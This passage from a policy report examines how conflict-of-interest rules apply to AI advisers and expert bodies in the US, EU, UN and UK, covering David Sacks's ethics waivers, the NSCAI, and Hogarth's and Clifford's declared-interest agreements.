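David Sacks became the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto in January 2025 as a special government employee. He remained a general partner of Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. In December 2024, after Trump had named him to the role, he wrote on X that he wanted to spend half his time guiding policy in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. But he kept some investments that were hard to sell, and on 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, granted him a waiver under section 208(b)(1). The waiver, as quoted in The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*, covers "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". The Lever called it a blanket waiver,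 which fairly describes the subjects it covers. On this wording, though, Sacks would still have needed to stay out of matters involving specific parties, such as an investigation of one crypto company in which he had a stake.

Warrington's main reason was that the remaining digital asset companies made up less than 3.8% of Sacks's investments. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted this figure in a letter to the Office of Government Ethics that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. Federal guidance allows officials to compare an interest with a person's total wealth, and someone may well care less about a small part of a fortune. But the percentage is a poor measure of the temptation. For an official with $500 million in investments, 3.8% would be $19 million, or 760 times the $25,000 that an official may own in one listed company while working on a rule for its industry.

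Warren asked for the total value of Sacks's investments and whether the ethics office had supported the waiver. According to the waiver, the White House had consulted the office but made the decision itself. President Trump had dismissed the office's Senate-confirmed director about a month earlier, and Warren asked whether the consultation came before or after the dismissal. She added that the public could not check the waiver's figures because Sacks's financial disclosure had not been released, and that he had not answered an earlier letter about his investments.

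A second waiver, in June 2025, dealt with his AI holdings, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025). *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (The Public's Radio) reported that he had sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. That count doesn't show how much the investments were worth or how many depended on federal policy, and almost any software company now has some tie to AI.

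Kathleen Clark, the law professor who had objected to Lourie's appointment, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. She had already called the crypto waiver "graft". She also compared the waiver to a presidential pardon issued in advance (Allyn, 2025). The comparison captures the practical effect, since a valid waiver removes the threat of prosecution under section 208. But Congress created these waivers and, unlike a pardon, they depend on full disclosure. Clark's stronger point is that the only judgement about whether the interest was too large came from a lawyer who worked for the president.

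Sacks dismissed the criticism on his podcast, *All-In*, and said he had divested hundreds of millions of dollars in investments. That answers the charge that he gave up nothing for the job, but not the objection to what he and Craft kept, some of which he may have had no easy way to sell.

Critics also asked how many days he had worked. In September 2025, Warren and seven other lawmakers calculated that he would have reached the limit on 29 May if he had worked every day since the inauguration, and on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Craft said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said he counted only days he worked as its AI and crypto adviser. That method is correct if it includes days in California when he did more than minimal government work, but the lawmakers noted that his total was not public.

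Sacks's appointment ended in March 2026, after about 14 months. AI Directory's *David Sacks leaves White House AI crypto role after SGE limit* reported his statement that he was no longer a special government employee and attributed this to the 130-day limit. Someone working half of each week would reach 130 days in 12 months, so the timing is consistent with a part-time role but doesn't confirm one.

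### Emil Michael

Emil Michael's case shows how the rules apply to a full-time official who sells a private holding. Michael, a former Uber executive, joined the Pentagon in 2025 as under secretary for research and engineering and had a holding in xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk. He obtained a certificate of divestiture in December 2025, the same month the Pentagon announced an agreement to use xAI's models, and sold the holding in January 2026. The Pentagon has said he complied with the ethics rules.

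The certificate would have let him postpone tax on any gain, but it did not remove the conflict. Until the sale, section 208 barred him from participating personally and substantially in a contract with xAI unless he had a waiver. The small-holding exemption did not apply because xAI's shares were not publicly traded.

These dates do not show that he broke the law. The government encourages officials to obtain a certificate before they sell, so a gap between the two is normal, and section 208 does not prohibit making a profit. Whether he violated it depends on whether he took part in the agreement. Advising on the terms or directly supervising the people who negotiated them could count as taking part, but being responsible for an office that worked on the agreement would not be enough. The Pentagon's statement is consistent with his not having taken part, and a written recusal from before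 the agreement would be the best evidence of that.

### Detachment 201

The Army's Detachment 201 recruits technology executives as part-time officers. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab who had worked at OpenAI. It commissioned others in 2026.

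The federal criminal code treats reserve officers as special government employees while they are on active duty solely for training. An executive with this status must obey section 208 while working for the Army. Because an employer's financial interests count as the employee's own, a Palantir executive could not advise the Army on a Palantir contract without a waiver, even if he owned no shares. He might also have to stay out of a decision about what kind of software to buy if only a few companies could supply it. But he could advise on how the Army should train its officers to use AI, because that is broad policy.

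Section 208 does not require the same executive to recuse himself from Palantir's business with the Defense Department when he returns to his civilian job, because he is no longer acting as a government officer. Other sections of the criminal code limit when officials may represent a company before the government, but the limits are looser for special government employees who serve 60 days or fewer in a year. Such an officer must mainly avoid representing the company in any matter that involves specific parties and that he also worked on for the government.

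The law thus requires recusal in only one direction. This makes sense for an expert who gives occasional advice on a narrow subject, but it works less well for a senior executive of a large supplier who also serves in the Army. He may learn what the Army plans to buy and then help the company decide what to offer. The ethics rules forbid officials to use non-public government information for private gain, but the executive will still know the Army's plans when he returns to his company job. Keeping the two jobs separate depends on the Army choosing assignments far from the company's business and on the company keeping him away from its Army contracts.

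### Who enforces the law

The Justice Department prosecutes offences under section 208, which carry a maximum sentence of one year in prison, or five if the official acted wilfully. The department can instead seek a civil penalty. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, lists two for the 2026 fiscal year in *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. Most officials may comply, agencies may deal with problems earlier, or prosecutors may seldom hear about them. Agency ethics staff must report any evidence of a crime that they receive, and attorney-client privilege does not protect what an employee tells them.

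An employee's own agency decides on discipline for breaches of the ethics regulations. The Office of Government Ethics can recommend discipline or order corrective action. Nobody outside the government can sue over a breach. An employee who discloses everything and follows an ethics official's advice in good faith cannot be disciplined. The employee can still be prosecuted, though prosecutors may take the disclosure and good-faith reliance on the advice into account.

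This system works best when the agency has no stake in the outcome. A junior employee who owns shares in a bidder is easy to replace, and the ethics staff have good reason to be strict. The system is much harder to apply strictly when the president has personally chosen the adviser, the president's own lawyer grants the waiver, and the president can fire the attorney general, who would have to prosecute.

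Democrats in Congress proposed tighter rules for special government employees in 2025, and Warren's letters about Sacks describe the gaps that mattered most in his case. The public could not see his financial disclosure or how many days he had worked, and officials could consult the ethics office and then ignore its advice. Publishing senior appointees' disclosures and day counts would take little effort, although some candidates might then refuse to serve. Giving the ethics office a veto over waivers would be a larger change, and would help only if the president could not easily replace the office's director.

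The regulations in force in July 2026 still set the limit at 130 days and let the appointing official decide on waivers. That month the ethics office exempted certain career employees from ethics reporting. Section 208 still applies to those employees, but conflicts are harder to find when fewer people have to report what they own.

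## Seats for company people on expert advisory bodies

An advisory body that wants to hear from AI companies can appoint company people as independent members, who speak for themselves, or as representative members, who give their employers' positions. It can also bar everyone who works for a developer and ask the companies for written evidence. In the invented incident-rule case, the government appointed the researcher as an independent member, but it could have chosen either of the other options.

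The choice affects what the chair hears. As a representative member, the researcher would argue for the narrow draft, and everyone would know whose view it was, but the committee wouldn't learn that she prefers the broad one. As an independent member, she could say so, but her job and shares would give people a reason to doubt the rest of her advice. If the government barred her, the committee would have no members with a stake in a developer, but also none who had seen a company's incident log.

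### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups that include outsiders and advise the president or a federal agency. These committees must have a charter, announce their meetings, normally hold them in public and make their papers available. Kathleen Clark found these safeguards missing from Linda Lourie's Pentagon appointment. A committee may close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets, and a committee on frontier AI will often have reason to do so.

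The Act, as quoted in the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. Neither the appointing authority nor any special interest may inappropriately influence the committee's advice.

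A committee can be balanced without its members being independent. An agency could seat a developer, a trade union and a civil liberties group, each with its own interest in the committee's advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that agencies must describe how they will achieve balance, including where they will look for candidates and who will evaluate the membership. This leaves agencies a lot of freedom, and courts seldom interfere. In 2020, however, a federal judge found that a presidential commission on law enforcement had broken the Act, partly because all its members came from law enforcement.

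Members' ethics duties depend on their status. According to a memo from the Office of Government Ethics (2005), the government appoints representative members to speak for a group with a financial or other stake in the matter, not to give their own best judgement. They aren't federal employees, so section 208 doesn't apply to them and they don't file the financial disclosures that special government employees do. Outsiders appointed for their individual judgement usually serve as special government employees. If the law that created the committee doesn't make members' status clear, the agency generally decides it.

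Agencies can avoid the ethics rules by calling members representatives. In 2004 the Office of Government Ethics warned that some agencies might be doing this mainly to spare members financial disclosure, which would be improper. The public would then hear seemingly independent expert judgement from someone who had disclosed no financial interests. A simple check is to ask whom a member speaks for. A policy director can represent a company, but expertise in a field such as machine learning does not make someone a representative.

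### The exemption for an outside job

Section 208 treats an employer's interests as the employee's own. Without an exemption, it would bar company staff who serve as special government employees from most advice about rules for their industry. Federal regulations therefore let those on advisory committees work on particular matters of general applicability, even if the matter affects an outside employer or a company they are about to join.

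According to ethics training from the Department of Health and Human Services, the matter must not have a "special or distinct effect" on the member or the employer, except as part of a class. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a chemist whose company is developing an AIDS vaccine may help write standards for all AIDS vaccine trials, because the standards would affect the company only as one of many organisations doing such research.

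The exemption also doesn't cover shares in the employer. The table shows when the researcher could take part without a waiver, assuming she serves on a federal committee as a special government employee and her company's shares are not publicly traded.

| What the committee is discussing | Does her job keep her out? | Do her unlisted shares keep her out? |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI strategy | No, because it is broad policy | No, because it is broad policy |
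| An incident rule for all AI developers | No, because of the exemption | Yes, if it would directly and predictably affect the company |
| A rule that would affect her company differently from its rivals | Yes | Yes |
| A contract with her company | Yes | Yes |

The exemption suits the drug industry better than frontier AI. Many organisations run vaccine trials, but a rule for the most capable models might cover five companies and seriously affect only one. Many of the people a committee most wants own shares in a developer, and would have to sell them or obtain a waiver under section 208(b)(3).

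The law is thus stricter about shares than about a salary. This distinction is easy to administer, but the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments were biased even when they were paid a flat fee.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president on developing AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. CNBC's *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington* (Javers, 2022) reported that Schmidt invested in AI start-ups while he was chairman without publicly disclosing it. It counted more than 50 investments in AI companies by Schmidt and entities connected to him during that time.

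One of former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's stakes was in Beacon, a small company that uses AI in freight logistics. The Denver Gazette's *Former Google CEO held stakes in AI companies while consulting federal government* noted that there was no evidence of an ethics breach. A spokesperson for Schmidt told CNBC that he had followed all the rules during his time on the commission. CNBC presented the case as an example of a wider problem, in which advisory committees greatly influence an industry while the public learns too little about their members' interests.

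Schmidt's many investments gave him broad exposure to AI, but they don't show that any recommendation was wrong or that he made it for money. The case still exposes a weakness in the legal distinction between broad policy and particular matters. In 2021 the commission recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion. Advice that general would normally fall outside section 208. An investor in one start-up may gain little from it, but an investor in more than 50 can expect some of them to benefit.

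The commission at first argued that it didn't have to hold open meetings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied. EPIC's *Playing Both Sides* also criticises the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt, his deputy Robert Work and the commission's executive director set up after the commission closed. A Schmidt fund finances the project, and EPIC calls it a privatised version of the commission. EPIC is not a neutral source, because it disagreed with the commission's policies as well as its structure. Still, a private project can promote the same recommendations without open meetings or a duty to be balanced.

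### From company staff to chief executives

In April 2022 the US Commerce Department appointed 27 people to the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress had created to advise the president. They included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and staff from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Nvidia, as well as academics and people from nonprofits. If Clark served as a special government employee, the exemption would have covered his job at Anthropic but not his stake in it. He may not have needed a waiver for that stake, because a committee advising on national AI strategy can do much of its work without considering a particular matter.

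In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed a new AI Safety and Security Board. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia (Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang), along with civil rights leaders, academics and public officials. That November the department published voluntary guidance, developed with the board, on how AI developers, cloud providers and others should protect critical infrastructure such as power grids. Chief executives are useful on such a board because they can commit their companies to the result. But their presence also makes it hard to know whether guidance describes what safety requires or what the companies were willing to accept. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees in January 2025, after the change of administration.

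The White House announced the first members of the current science council in March 2026 (*President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*). There were 13, with room for up to 24, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. They included Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and the investor Marc Andreessen. David Sacks, who had received two ethics waivers as the White House's AI adviser, became co-chair with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office.

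R&D World's *7 of 13* counted seven chief executives or co-founders of technology companies, two technology investors and one academic, the physicist John Martinis. The Act's balance requirement depends partly on a committee's functions. These members may be well suited to advise on building data centres quickly, but they are a narrow group to advise on what AI developers should have to disclose.

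The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council as a gathering of the nation's "foremost luminaries" in its field. This suggests that the White House wants members' individual judgement and not their companies' positions, although a description on a website doesn't settle anyone's legal status. If Huang and Su serve as special government employees, they would need waivers to advise on export rules for AI chips, or would have to stay out. Few companies make such chips, so the rules could have a distinct effect on Nvidia and AMD, and the exemption wouldn't cover either executive's shares anyway. If they serve as representatives, section 208 doesn't apply, but the president should treat what they say as the chip industry's position.

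### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act is stricter about the experts who help enforce it. Article 68 provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel can warn the office that a model poses a risk across the EU, so its opinions could lead to action against a particular developer.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one, during their two-year term if this could affect their independence. Past employment does not disqualify them. For example, Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, is a member.

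Applicants must also declare other interests. The form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) covers:

- jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and seats on decision-making bodies in the past five years
- research support in the same period, including support to the applicant's institution
- investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its voting rights
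- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect
- expert testimony and posts in which the applicant argued for an interest or an opinion
- relevant interests of a spouse, parents or children

Commission staff decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict of interest, including one that others might reasonably perceive. If it does, they can reject the applicant or impose limits, such as excluding the member from drafting an opinion or voting on it. The Commission publishes members' declarations, and the AI Office can dismiss someone who breaks the rules.

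The EU and American rules differ most over jobs and shares. A company employee can advise a US committee on rules for the whole industry, but may have to stay out because of a few hundred dollars of unlisted shares. In the EU, the job disqualifies the employee, while the Commission considers larger shareholdings case by case. The American approach gives committees knowledge from inside the companies, but the European one deals better with loyalty to an employer, which selling shares doesn't remove.

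LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reports that the 2024 draft of the EU rule required experts to have no conflicts of interest at all, and that the Commission narrowed this to independence from AI providers. Working for a think tank or for copyright holders therefore does not automatically disqualify an expert, though the Commission could still find that it creates a conflict.

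The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies had invested heavily in universities to influence regulators indirectly, and that only a panel without any conflicts of interest could be impartial. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argued instead that leading experts often have research grants or testing contracts from industry, and that this is acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

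The final rule is a compromise between these positions. It generally excludes an expert who personally tests models under contract for a developer. It is less clear about an expert whose nonprofit employer holds the contract, because the text refers to the expert's own relationships. The declaration would reveal the tie, and Commission staff would have to decide whether it matters. This may be sensible, but it makes the panel's independence depend heavily on case-by-case decisions.

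Companies can still give their views through a separate body. In June 2026 the European Commission also appointed an Advisory Forum, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and industry sits on it alongside civil society and academia. This in effect separates representatives from the independent experts on the panel. The researcher's company could send its policy director to the forum without anyone mistaking that person's arguments for the panel's.

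### The United Nations panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI calls itself independent, but some of its members work for AI companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Andrei Neznamov of the Russian bank Sberbank among its 40 members.

The rules allow their membership. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) excludes only employees of the UN system and allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. The secretary-general recommends the members, and the General Assembly appoints them. The panel assesses research and may not prescribe policy, so a member's conflict of interest has less direct effects than it would on a panel whose warning could lead to an investigation.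 But the panel's reports help governments decide which risks to take seriously.

Members serve "in their personal capacity". António Guterres, the secretary-general, told reporters that this made them independent of any government, company or institution, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. This means that Barral doesn't speak for Google and that Google has no right to instruct her, but a member can still anticipate what an employer expects. Governments can create the same problem. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the General Assembly approved the appointments, Ukraine raised concerns about a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia.

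The UN relies mainly on disclosure. Its final resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so after appointment. An earlier draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged them to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, nor does it say when a member should stay out of a discussion.

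In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel's first report did not declare members' interests. That report named the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They proposed publishing every member's interests and setting up a permanent committee to handle conflicts and recusals. They also disclosed that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. Their publisher disclosed receiving money from the Omidyar Network.

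The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the disclosure rules help keep the panel's advice impartial and that the panel's findings need no UN approval. That exemption protects the panel from its host, but readers can't judge how a Meta employee's interests affected a chapter unless they know what the employee declared and whether anyone acted on it. Publishing the declarations would let outsiders check whether people with a stake in a subject had written the section about it, though the experiments on disclosure suggest that it wouldn't remove members' biases.

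### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, gives company staff a more limited role in the writing. Companies comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to do with the comments.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the original procedures, does not bar anyone from taking part. It lets the chair, Yoshua Bengio, choose the writers and make the final decisions on content. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to a separate panel that advises him, and members who still disagree with a near-final draft can ask for it to include their views. Reports should also be transparent about contributors' interests.

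The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), names 18 companies and other industry organisations as reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The listed writers come mostly from universities, research institutes and nonprofits, and jointly had full discretion over the content. The UK government made a stronger claim about the first edition, stating that industry had no influence over its content, but on the same page it thanked industry reviewers for valuable input, which the writers had included where needed. A company whose comment changes a sentence has had some influence, so it is more accurate to say that companies could persuade the writers but not overrule them.

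The second edition lists contributors' affiliations, which give readers less information about company ties than a declaration of interests would. It lists Gaël Varoquaux, one of its senior advisers, under Inria, a French public research institute, but leaves out his role at the company :probabl, which Casper and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier. Naming one affiliation is common in research, and senior advisers don't control the text, so the omission is no sign of undue influence.

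### What each design costs

| Seat or body | Can current AI company staff join? | What do members declare? | Who decides? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US committee, representative member | Yes, to speak for the company | No federal financial disclosure | The appointing agency | The member's candid opinion |
| US committee, special government employee | Yes, under section 208 and its exemptions | Finances, often confidentially | The appointing agency | Public trust, and expertise when the member must stay out |
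| EU scientific panel | No, if the job or contract could affect independence | Jobs, funding, investments and family interests, all published | The European Commission | Current knowledge from inside companies |
| UN scientific panel | Yes, in a personal capacity | Financial, professional and personal interests | The secretary-general recommends, and the General Assembly appoints | Public trust, while declarations remain unpublished |
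| International AI Safety Report | No rule against it, but companies mainly review drafts | Interests should be transparent; the 2026 edition lists affiliations | The chair | Heavy reliance on one person's judgement |

Exclusion also shrinks the pool of experts, and the same people serve on several bodies. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU panel. At least ten of the 60 EU panel members listed on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, including Bengio, also wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 safety report. They may well be the best people available, but governments should not count agreement among the three bodies as three independent opinions.

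Losing the inside knowledge of company employees matters less if a body can demand information from companies. A member leading one of the EU panel's tasks can, with the support of a third of the panel, ask the AI Office to obtain information from a developer. The office can refuse, and the process will be slower than asking a fellow member who works for the company. Still, when the panel held a special meeting in October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, it had a possible way to get company records without having an employee as a member.

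The UN panel has no such power. Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel's report warned about developers testing their own models, yet relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Removing company employees from the panel would not solve that problem, because most of the evidence would still come from the companies.

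## British agreements for part-time chairs and advisers

British departments have tended to negotiate terms with individuals, whereas the United States and the EU rely mainly on general laws. When a department wants a part-time chair or adviser with business interests in AI, its permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant, typically agrees with that person what they must sell, which decisions they must stay out of and what they must keep confidential.

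### The code and its limits

The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* sets the general rules for non-executive board members, who oversee a public body without running it from day to day. Members must publicly declare any private interests, including those of close family, that conflict with their public duties or might appear to. They must stay out of discussions and decisions in which they have a financial interest, or a non-financial interest that might suggest a danger of bias. The rule on non-financial interests covers friendships, loyalties and causes, which section 208 mostly does not cover.

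Two parts of the code are hard to reconcile. Members must ensure that no conflict arises, or "could reasonably be perceived to arise", between their public duties and private interests. Read literally, this would rule out most dual roles involving an AI company. But members must also consider, with the department's advice, how best to manage any conflicts, which implies that some are acceptable. In the AI cases, departments have treated conflicts as something to manage.

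The government treats a breach of the code as a breach of the person's terms of appointment. The person may lose the post, but breaking the code is not in itself a crime. Misusing official information is more serious because it can be a breach of confidence or an offence under insider-dealing law. Enforcement of the other rules depends largely on the department that wanted the person appointed.

Individual terms can also go further than a general law. A permanent secretary can ban new investments, set the price at which someone sells shares, or restrict what they do after leaving. But the terms depend on what officials think to ask for, so two people with similar interests may get different ones. Under the code itself, members who take a job during their term only have to inform the chair or the department in advance and allow them to comment, and don't need their consent.

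### Ian Hogarth's terms

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023 and remained chair as it became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out the main terms he agreed with the permanent secretary.

Hogarth could not keep investments directly related to the institute's work, which officials identified as Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and arranged to receive no personal financial gain from his Stability AI shares. He also sold his investment in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials had judged it out of scope.

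He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial stake, and not to share non-public information from his public role with outside interests. The procurement rule alone would have been weak protection because the institute mainly tested models rather than buying them, so the sales mattered much more.

Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital fund. He agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and to step back from any direct economic interest in them. An exception allowed him to remain a passive minority investor in a collective fund. He could otherwise continue his normal business, including chairing Phasecraft, a quantum computing company.

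Hogarth had declared other financial interests that officials considered unrelated to the institute, and they imposed no conditions on those. The department did not list them all, so outsiders could see which investments officials considered relevant but could not check that judgement against everything he had declared.

### What the price rule removes

Hogarth sold his shares at their June 2023 price, regardless of what they were worth when he sold them. The department said this would stop him benefiting from anything that happened after his appointment. The American rules for Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who sold a holding in xAI, had no such condition.

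Suppose the new chair of a public body has three AI investments: shares in a developer that the body will test, a 2% passive stake in a fund that owns £5 million of the same developer's stock, and shares in a data-centre builder that officials consider out of scope. Each investment is worth £100,000 when she takes the post. Six months later, when she sells her own shares in the developer, all three investments have risen to £160,000 each.

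| Her interest | Rise in value since appointment | What she can keep of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Her own shares in the developer | £60,000 | Nothing, because she must sell at £100,000 |
| Her 2% passive share of the fund's £5 million holding | £60,000 | All of it |
| Her shares in the data-centre builder | £60,000 | All of it |

If she paid £20,000 for the developer's shares, she also keeps the £80,000 profit she had made by the time she was appointed. That seems fair, since she had no public power then. The rule covers only the gain that her public work might have caused.

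The buyer gets the £60,000 that she gives up. This doesn't matter much for her independence if the buyer is a stranger, but if the buyer is a business partner or a friend, she may still care how well the developer does. A department could deal with this by publishing the buyer's name or requiring a sale at the market price, with the extra £60,000 going to charity.

A fixed price and a price cap also work differently if the shares fall. Suppose they drop to £70,000 before she can sell. With a fixed price of £100,000, a buyer would have to overpay, so the arrangement works only if someone has already committed to buy at that price. With a cap of £100,000, she sells for £70,000 and loses £30,000. Until she sells, she therefore has a reason to avoid decisions that would hurt the developer, even though she can gain nothing by helping it. The department described Hogarth's price as fixed, whereas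 Matt Clifford's later terms set a maximum.

### Matt Clifford's terms as an adviser

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a venture capital firm that helps people start technology companies. In 2022 he became the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which uses public money to fund high-risk research. In January 2025, after leading the review behind the government's AI action plan, he also became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser.

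*Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) sets out his terms. Their "Scope" was much broader than Hogarth's, covering any company with a significant part of its business in AI applications, model training, AI safety tools, digital skills in the UK, or computing and digital infrastructure. A broad definition was sensible because Clifford had shares in about 40 companies and stakes in several funds.

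The terms froze most of his investments within the Scope instead of making him sell them. During his appointment he could not make new investments, take part in decisions to invest or sell, or change the size of his shareholdings without the permanent secretary's written consent. When allowing a sale, the permanent secretary could also decide whether he kept any gain made since the day before his appointment. Passive fund stakes were also frozen if they gave him an interest of more than about £2,500 in a single company. He also had to stay out of every public procurement decision.

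The exception was Faculty, whose shares Clifford had to make reasonable efforts to sell as soon as he could, for no more than their price when he signed the agreement. If nobody had valued them in the previous 12 months, he and the company would work out a price and discuss it with the department. He had sold them all by February 2025.

A freeze on an adviser's investments stops him from trading on what he learns, but he still benefits if government policy raises their value. Eric Schmidt's broad portfolio raised the same problem. Selling stakes in dozens of start-ups would have removed more of the conflict, but it might have taken longer than the one-year appointment.

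The conditions on his work at Entrepreneur First were unusually demanding. He remained its chief executive, but while he was an adviser and for ten weeks afterwards, he could not make investment decisions, give the firm investment advice, or advise its portfolio companies within the Scope. He also agreed that the firm would not invest in any company within the Scope that he had advised or coached since his appointment. The permanent secretary could lift these restrictions by confirming in writing that the adviser had no commercially valuable confidential knowledge about policy for the relevant part of the sector.

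Ten weeks is short if an adviser knows about plans that will take years to carry out. The restriction covered investing and advising, but not taking a job at an AI developer. Even if it had, it would have expired well before Clifford joined Anthropic, because he left the adviser's post in 2025, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*.

In another clause, the department said it did not expect a conflict between the adviser's post and his roles as chair of ARIA and vice-chair of the AI Safety Institute. He was to tell the permanent secretary if he thought one had arisen. The department's expectation was optimistic, because an adviser on the opportunities of AI may want the government to adopt it quickly, while a safety institute may find reasons to wait. He could also have to advise on research spending that would affect ARIA. The department was relying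 on him to notice a conflict that it had already told him it did not expect, though this does not mean he handled any such question badly.

### What the public could see

An agreement reassures the public only if people can find out what is in it. Clifford led the action plan review from 22 July to 3 September 2024. On 12 September someone asked for his declaration of interests under the Freedom of Information Act. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied on 10 October and published the declaration the same day, citing the public interest. Its *Response* (2024) added that the department held no total for the number of conflicts identified, but that the permanent secretary had agreed "comprehensive and robust mitigations".

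Officials elsewhere in government keep more systematic records. Under the *Non-executive board member declaration of interests process*, they assess how each interest relates to a department's work and whether any conflict is actual, potential or perceived, then decide how to manage it. They update the register twice a year. Such a record would have made it easy to answer the question about Clifford's conflicts.

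In January 2025 Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* reported that Clifford's public register omitted his seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, an investment firm focused on AI. He had joined the board in June 2024, a month before the review began. When asked about the omission, the department said he had left the firm, but the firm's website still listed him. Hakluyt Capital then said he had stepped down that week, as the newsletter began asking questions.

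Clifford replied that the role was unpaid, that he had attended no advisory board meetings and that he had not advised on any AI company. He said he believed the department's mitigations dealt with any actual or perceived conflict. The department said he had declared all relevant outside interests to it. Democracy for Sale also understood that he had told officials about Hakluyt, but the department did not explain why the role was missing from the register.

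On that account, Clifford told the department as required, but the department failed to tell the public. The register still didn't mention Hakluyt Capital after an update in February 2025, and its entry for previous outside roles was "None declared".

The newsletter also found that the register omitted interests held through Entrepreneur First. One was in Accurx, which sells software to the National Health Service. The firm held a stake of about 12% in Accurx for Clifford and other investors. Clifford said he had never worked on health policy that touched on Accurx's business. The newsletter understood that officials had considered the firm's investments commercially sensitive. The February register did list Clifford's unpaid directorship of Accurx and four investments held through a related partnership.

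A more recent declaration has even less detail. In August 2026 Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) explained how the government's programme for backing British AI companies had chosen its managing partner. Ashman was selected from more than 60 candidates in a five-stage competition in which ministers played no part. As a civil servant, she isn't a non-executive board member under the 2019 code. She stays out of decisions that raise a real or perceived conflict, on terms agreed with the permanent secretary, but the declaration doesn't give those terms or name any of her interests.

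### The ARIA chair joins Anthropic

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford, still chair of ARIA, intended to work for Anthropic. By then a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade sponsored ARIA. The science minister, McDonald, wrote in a letter to Parliament that officials had assessed whether they could reduce the actual or perceived conflicts enough for Clifford to stay.

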